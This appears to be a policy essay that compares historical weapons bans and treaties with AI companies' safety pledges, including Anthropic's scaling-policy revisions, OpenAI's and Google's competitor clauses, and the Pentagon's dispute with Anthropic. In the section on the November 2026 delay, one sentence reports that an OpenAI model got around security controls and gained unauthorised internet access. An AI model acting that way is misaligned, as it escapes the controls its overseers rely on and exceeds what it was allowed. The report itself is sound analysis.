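Governments rejected a Swedish proposal to ban blinding lasers in the 1970s, and the United States resisted regulation until 1995. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development that year, though it meant most of them to disable sensors, not eyes. So governments gave up something by accepting the ban, but not much.

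The sources disagree about the military value of blinding lasers. Watts argues that a laser can hit only what is in its line of sight, so it does little that a rifle can't. Scharre and Lamberth write that blinding lasers would undoubtedly have had military value. Both can be right if the lasers were useful but added little to the weapons that remain legal. The ban permits lasers that find ranges, guide weapons or dazzle an enemy temporarily, so armies kept nearly everything they wanted from lasers. The question of how much a weapon adds also arose over anti-personnel mines, which an army can give up more easily if it keeps its anti-tank mines.

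Horror at a weapon does less to make a ban last than it seems to. The ban on blinding lasers forbids soldiers to blind an enemy with a laser but allows them to kill him with one, which Crootof calls morally bizarre. The Red Cross argued that laser blindness was incurable, but according to an article in Just Security, new treatments are making this untrue. The ban more probably depends on its wording, which is narrow enough for armies to comply without changing much. If it depended mainly on the injury being incurable, better medicine would weaken it.

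Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offers the ban on blinding lasers as a model for later bans. Crootof objects that the laser ban is a poor guide, since nearly every factor on her list favoured it. The case shows that governments can ban a weapon before they field it, but it is weak evidence about weapons that armies badly want, which have caused most reversals.

### Biological weapons

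On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union might do. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, had opposed giving up biological weapons. They suggested that the Soviet Union was working on such weapons and wanted the United States to be able to retaliate in kind. Nixon's science advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, replied that germs were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and so would add little to the power of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Public anger also mattered. After an army nerve-gas test in Utah killed thousands of sheep in 1968, the press and Congress began to ask about programmes that few people had known existed. When the National Security Council met a week before the announcement,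 only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the biological programme. Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his advisers thought useful.

This decision fits the factors well, except for verification. The people who made it thought the weapons had little value, the public found them horrible, and the rule was simple. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which extended the ban to other countries, has no inspection system. Watts cites Gregory Koblentz, a specialist on biological weapons, who explains that making them takes the same skills, materials and equipment as making vaccines and other drugs.

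The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, ran part of its secret programme through a network of supposedly civilian research institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

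*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons had limited strategic value, which made restraint easier. That fits the United States, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still invested heavily in biological ones. Watts's account contains the same tension. He lists the advantages of biological weapons for an attacker, including potency, surprise and the difficulty of defence, but writes elsewhere that they never seemed to offer enough military advantage. Military value evidently depends on who is judging it, which makes it a less reliable predictor than the three lists suggest.

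Ken Alibek, a leading Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation of biological weapons. Soviet scientists could therefore justify their work by the belief that their rival was still developing such weapons. That belief was false, and their government could not cite it publicly without admitting to its own programme. Inspections on both sides might have disproved it. They would also have removed much of the gain from cheating, which was large because the United States had given up the weapons and could not detect the Soviet breach.

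The United States did not reverse its pledge when it learned that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials had renounced biological weapons because they did not want them, and a Soviet stock of anthrax gave them no new reason to. Such a pledge can survive a rival's breach, but it shows little about whether its maker would give up something it wanted. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention as generally successful with some exceptions. That is a fair description of its members' conduct, but the Soviet exception was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history.

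### A limit that could rise

Most agreements leave an unhappy member with a choice between staying and leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end, and most of the relevant provisions covered withdrawal by a single state. The naval treaties of the 1930s added a third option, an escalator clause that let members raise a limit, rather than abandon it, in response to a non-member's shipbuilding.

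The London Naval Treaty of 1930 contained such a clause, but no one ever used it. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes an argument, never settled, about what the United States could do if another member used the clause to build more light cruisers. The Secretary of the Navy thought the United States could respond by building heavy cruisers, but a leading admiral and a senator disagreed. The treaty's limits hardly constrained the United States anyway, because Congress would not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed.

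The treaty of 1936 was simpler because it limited only the size of ships and guns, not national totals. Britain, France and the United States agreed that new battleships would not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. Because Japan had walked out of the conference, the treaty allowed 16-inch guns if Japan or Italy did not accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States redesigned its next battleships to carry 16-inch guns. Britain had complied early by ordering 14-inch guns and could not accept the delay of changing them, so it built five battleships that were weaker because of their smaller guns.

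The tonnage clause required more from the members. If an outsider built a ship above the limit, a member could exceed it too, but only as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the others what it planned and why, and then consult them to keep the increase small. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above the limit, and said they would take silence as proof that it was. Japan declined to answer. In June the three governments signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons, and Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 for the time being.

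They had guessed correctly. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. Japan therefore acted first, and the members' response stopped well short of matching it. They raised their limit by 29 per cent, while the *Yamato* was more than 70 per cent above the old limit. The members had about as clear a rival-use reason as there could be, and they used it to loosen their promise instead of abandoning it. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol, by contrast, released a government completely once an enemy used gas.

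The higher ceiling lasted only until war began in September 1939, and it did nothing about cheating by a country that had accepted the old one. Germany agreed to a limit of 35,000 tons in a 1937 treaty with Britain, but the *Bismarck*, which it was building at the time, displaced more than 41,000. An escalator clause needs a quantity that governments can measure, and the naval powers found even a ship's tonnage hard to measure from abroad. It is hard to see how a similar clause could have worked for gas, where restraint held because the line between using none and using some was clear.

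### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests, and resumed in September because the other two had kept testing. President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not test anyway. For the next 34 months none of the three governments tested a nuclear weapon.

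The moratorium consisted of separate promises with different terms. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower let the American promise lapse and committed only to announcing any new tests in advance. In February 1960 France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara. The Soviet Union could have called France a Western power and treated its condition for resuming as met, but it did not test for another eighteen months.

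On 30 August 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, blaming Western threats and the French tests. The first explosion came two days later, and more than fifty followed by early November, including the largest in history. The timing weakens the official reasons. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting to it. France had tested three times in 1960 and again in April 1961, and the Soviet Union had not resumed its own tests after any of the first three. The tension over Berlin probably did influence the decision, but as a reason to show strength rather than as a response to anyone's nuclear tests.

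The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion and testing in the atmosphere the following April. In the American case, the rival's tests seem to have been the real cause, since American governments had kept to the moratorium for nearly two years after their formal promise ended. Resuming second was a considerable disadvantage because each government could detect the other's large explosions but not the months of preparation before them. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that he would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium".

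He did not get inspections either. The United States asked for seven a year to check suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which avoided the dispute by allowing underground tests. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where instruments outside a country's borders could detect them.

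All the factors had improved since 1958. The rule was clear, and members could check compliance from a distance. They gave up little, because they could keep testing weapons underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode hundreds more bombs. The treaty therefore did much more to reduce radioactive fallout than to slow the arms race. Its exit clause lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. That notice period is short; Finke reports that even four months would fall at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. No member has used the clause. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but none of the three original members cited either country as a reason to leave.

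## Pledges by AI companies

An AI company can drop a promise on the day it announces the change, whereas a member of the 1963 test-ban treaty must give three months' notice before leaving. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies gave competition as a reason. Two days after its change, however, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to give up two other limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

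### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 arguing that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would let the contract lapse. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a set of principles that included four kinds of AI application Google would not design or deploy:

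- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's ban on technologies whose main purpose is to injure arguably did not cover the work its staff had objected to, which was software that sorts drone video for a human analyst. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces on such things as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. That October, however, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

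Google moved back towards military work well before it changed the list. It won a share of a cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021 and a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. When employees held sit-ins against the Israeli contract in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 of them.

In February 2025 Google replaced the four exclusions with a general commitment to use human oversight and to respect international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They named no rival, and did not argue that anyone had built a weapon that Google could not match because of its promise.

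The argument that rivals will use the technology is weak here. In 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all opened their models to some American military or intelligence work, so competition for government business at home explains the timing at least as well as competition with China does. The staff protest that had led to the promise was also much weaker by then. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military personnel.

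### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

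Anthropic's promise always had an exception for what competitors might do. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote set a lower bar, under which Anthropic might reduce its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

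The company kept the promise when it first mattered. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its models had passed the threshold. It later wrote that the cost had been reasonable.

It also revised the policy often. The changelog in the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records each change:

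| Version | Date | Changes that bear on how strict the promise was |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
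| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of competitors; adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, ask for outside review of risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Full risk reports must go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with ordinary clearance |

Some of these changes loosened the policy. Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments after finishing one round of evaluations three days past the three-month deadline. It disclosed this lapse and three other departures from the policy's wording, and judged that none had made its models appreciably less safe (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

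### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rewrite of 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plans for itself include ambitious security research and complete logs of its AI development. It also publishes a roadmap of goals that it says are not hard commitments.

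The company justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, much like the one two rival states face over a new weapon. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

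This makes the change an anticipatory reversal. Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026 because it expected a careless rival to overtake it while it sat out the race, which had not yet happened. The 2024 footnote already covered the case of a careless rival that had passed a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic did not invoke it. The company also overstated how strict its old promise had been when it wrote that it had made the promise "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

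The announcement that accompanied version 3.0 suggests why the footnote was not enough. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models came out before such studies finished.
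- American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which called the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

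Only the second and third of these have much to do with other parties, and neither concerns a competitor's misconduct. If Anthropic had reached a level that required impossible safeguards, it would have had to stop under its old promise even if every competitor had behaved perfectly. Competitors still matter, because a pause costs a company much less if its rivals pause too. Anthropic probably acted partly because of what it expected competitors to do, and partly because it feared that it could not keep its promise and stay in business.

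### Three scenarios about competitors

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a conditional pledge, set out in an appendix. In version 3.4, the pledge describes three scenarios, two of which depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
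| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significantly better measure, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

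The scenarios leave out the case that worried Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful rivals, and it has promised no delay. Both scenarios that require a delay apply only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it has not promised one when it is uncertain. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Governments have faced the same difficulty with weapons they could not observe, but most arms treaties bind their members until someone shows a reason to leave.

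The company added a sentence to version 3.1 to make clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. The sentence preserves the option to pause but not the obligation that made the 2023 text a pledge.

### The case for the change and the case against it

Anthropic's argument can be put as a comparison of two risks. The first is the risk that its continued work adds to the world. The second is the extra risk that others would create if it stopped, because they would lose its safety research and its example, and less careful firms would lead. A pause reduces total risk if the first is larger than the second. For example, with hypothetical figures of 2 in 1,000 for the first risk and 1 in 1,000 for the second, Anthropic should pause, and if the figures were swapped, it should continue. The company wrote only that a unilateral pause "could" make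 the world less safe.

*b* is hard to estimate, and some of what Anthropic does lowers it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that a leading company speeds up the field. If so, a pause by Anthropic would slow its rivals a little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends being in front as a way to start a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because rivals want to match them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become more interested in that practice. There is some evidence that practices spread between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and several legislatures later required such frameworks.

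Critics called version 3.0 a broken promise, and their strongest argument concerns its timing. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models approached the levels at which it might have had to pause. People may have relied on the promise, including employees who joined because of it and officials who treated voluntary policies as a reason to wait before regulating. They had no chance to object, since the company published the new policy on the day it took effect. Anthropic's amendment rules require only that the board approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the company publish the text by the effective date.

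The company has partly answered this criticism. It had always described the policy as a living document, and it made the change openly and explained it before reaching the levels in question. It could have kept the old promise in name and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Version 3.0 also created duties that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them, and the board and the trust must both approve.

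The roadmap gives a little evidence that these softer goals work. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. But a company that sets its own goals and grades its own progress is likely to meet a fair number of them, and none of the goals would require it to stop.

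Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises Anthropic, attacks the strategy behind its policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety. He considers the leading safety standard "woefully inadequate". He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not, which seems a fair summary of its conduct in 2026.

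### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

The threshold for automating AI research became important sooner than Anthropic's critics or supporters might have expected. Under version 3.4, the company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI to progress at double the previous rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and double the rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

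Anthropic rewrote this definition twice in five months. The July revision made the threshold harder to cross by excluding a case that readers had raised, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

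Three weeks later the company delayed the start of training on its next model until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to any incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. The company planned to use the time to protect its models better from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act on their users' intentions and on human values. It was also moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work.

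As far as an outsider can tell, nothing in the appendix required Anthropic to pause. OpenAI had also been training very powerful models, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It could hardly have had strong evidence that all its competitors were careful either, since one of OpenAI's most powerful models had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, after which OpenAI delayed training them in September. Anthropic therefore paused briefly in a situation for which it had refused to promise a pause.

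This only slightly weakens the argument that competition makes restraint impossible. Six weeks is a short delay, and investors evidently did not expect it to cost much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the news. Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

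The assumption that rivals would press on looks weaker than it did in February. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. Their statements of support were not an agreement to slow down, though a lawsuit soon accused them of colluding. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That concern is about rival governments, so a change of heart by American companies would not remove it.

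### OpenAI's military ban and its competitor clause

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". On 10 January it published shorter rules that kept the ban on developing or using weapons but dropped the general military ban. The Intercept, an American news site, noticed the change two days later. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It did not cite a rival as a reason for the change. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

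OpenAI did cite rivals in its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The version published in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

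Google made a similar reservation on the day it dropped its weapons promise. In a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The policies differ mainly in what a competitor has to do first:

| Policy | What releases the company | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
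| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing; a promise to delay applies only if it leads or its competitors are careful | Publish risk reports, and compare itself with competitors if it relies on their conduct |

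OpenAI's clause is the closest to the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, because both require a rival to act first and both limit the response. It is weaker, though, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, while the treaty's members had to explain themselves to each other.

### Scoring the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it), label AI-generated content, and report what their systems can and can't do.

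Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned these promises into a rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and scored the 16 companies on their publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

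These scores measure disclosure, so they are only a rough guide to how many promises the companies broke. A firm with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. But rivals have no reason to trust a promise that outsiders can't check. The authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and China's Zhipu, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic dropped a very similar promise in 2026. It may still comply with the letter of the Seoul text, which lets each company choose its own thresholds,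 but its policy of not promising a pause unless competitors meet certain conditions is hard to reconcile with that text.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Because the criteria come from other industries, a low score shows that a framework is thin, not necessarily that the company broke a promise. Some signatories broke the Seoul terms more clearly by missing the Paris deadline, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, published only a draft in time and then missed its own date for the final version.

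### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests whether a company will keep a limit when a powerful customer wants it removed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, and its models ran on classified systems, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". This account of the contract comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

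In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Pentagon officials said that they did not plan to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces lawfully use a product. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. More reliable models might therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons.

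Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy on the day Hegseth met Amodei, but there is evidence that it did not weaken the policy to please the Pentagon. At least one goal in the accompanying roadmap is dated 19 February, five days before the meeting, and the rewrite of the policy must have begun even earlier, given its size. The new policy also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for.

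Competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least in outline. xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems. Within a day or so of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced a classified contract that also allowed all lawful purposes, though it said that it and the department shared limits against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Critics pointed out that these limits rested largely on existing law and policy, which the government can change. OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later.

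The Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude, but on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", a label Congress had designed mainly for foreign threats. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

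In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes her finding that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". Under her ruling, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it may not punish the company by telling Pentagon contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

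In Washington, the federal appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, a supplier's promise of restraint can be evidence that it is a security risk, and the evidence is stronger the more firmly the supplier means the promise.

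On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse writes that the court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the government.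 Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work.

The Pentagon could get the technology elsewhere after Anthropic refused. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause by arguing that a limit is pointless when competitors will not share it, and by that reasoning one would have expected it to give way to the Pentagon too. But keeping the promise to pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, whereas keeping the limits on weapons and surveillance lost it a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million, and exposed it to the government's anger. The limits were also easier to keep, because Anthropic could refuse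 without anyone else's cooperation and could tell whether a contract allowed mass surveillance much more easily than whether a model had crossed a threshold.

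## Government pledges on military AI

On 30 March 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, the Pentagon's second most senior official, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He also warned that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate such authority, and would then have to decide how to compete. Ten years later, Anthropic took a similar position when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

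The Sussex pledge of 1916 also came with a reason for abandoning it, but that reason was something Britain was already doing, while Work's was something a rival might do later. Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, was more worried. That summer he said he did not expect adversaries to be as careful about civilians as Americans were, and that an enemy who cared less could decide faster.

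Work's exception for speed covers more cases than it appears to. Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches them to automatic. Suppose a base detects ten attacking drones 1,000 metres away, flying at 50 metres a second. The defenders have 20 seconds, so an operator who needs five seconds to approve each target can deal with only four. Work's exception would then apply even if the rival had delegated nothing to machines and a person was steering every drone. Unlike the line between using gas and not using it, a limit based on human reaction time loosens whenever attackers become faster or more numerous.

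### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Work's promise was stricter than the Pentagon's written policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit developing or using fully autonomous weapons.

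The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no single level suited every weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so it can come well before the attack. A commander could probably meet the requirement by choosing a stretch of sea and a two-hour period before releasing a weapon to find enemy warships there by itself.

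The firmer obligations are procedural. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Some types are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Testers must show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or requests an operator's input. If the weapon changes through machine learning, they must test it again.

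The 2023 revision clarified which weapons need the senior review. A Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically change the policy, but thought the policy inadequate. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, points out that the revised policy does not apply to the CIA.

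A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive's purpose was to let the department build these weapons safely and legally if it ever needed them, but would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the department had been much clearer in 2019 about whether it had ever used the review process, so outsiders now know less about how the rule works in practice.

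Some officials still describe the directive as a ban. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 an unnamed defence official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be true of what the armed forces have done so far, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

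### The update Trump ordered

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. His memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that.

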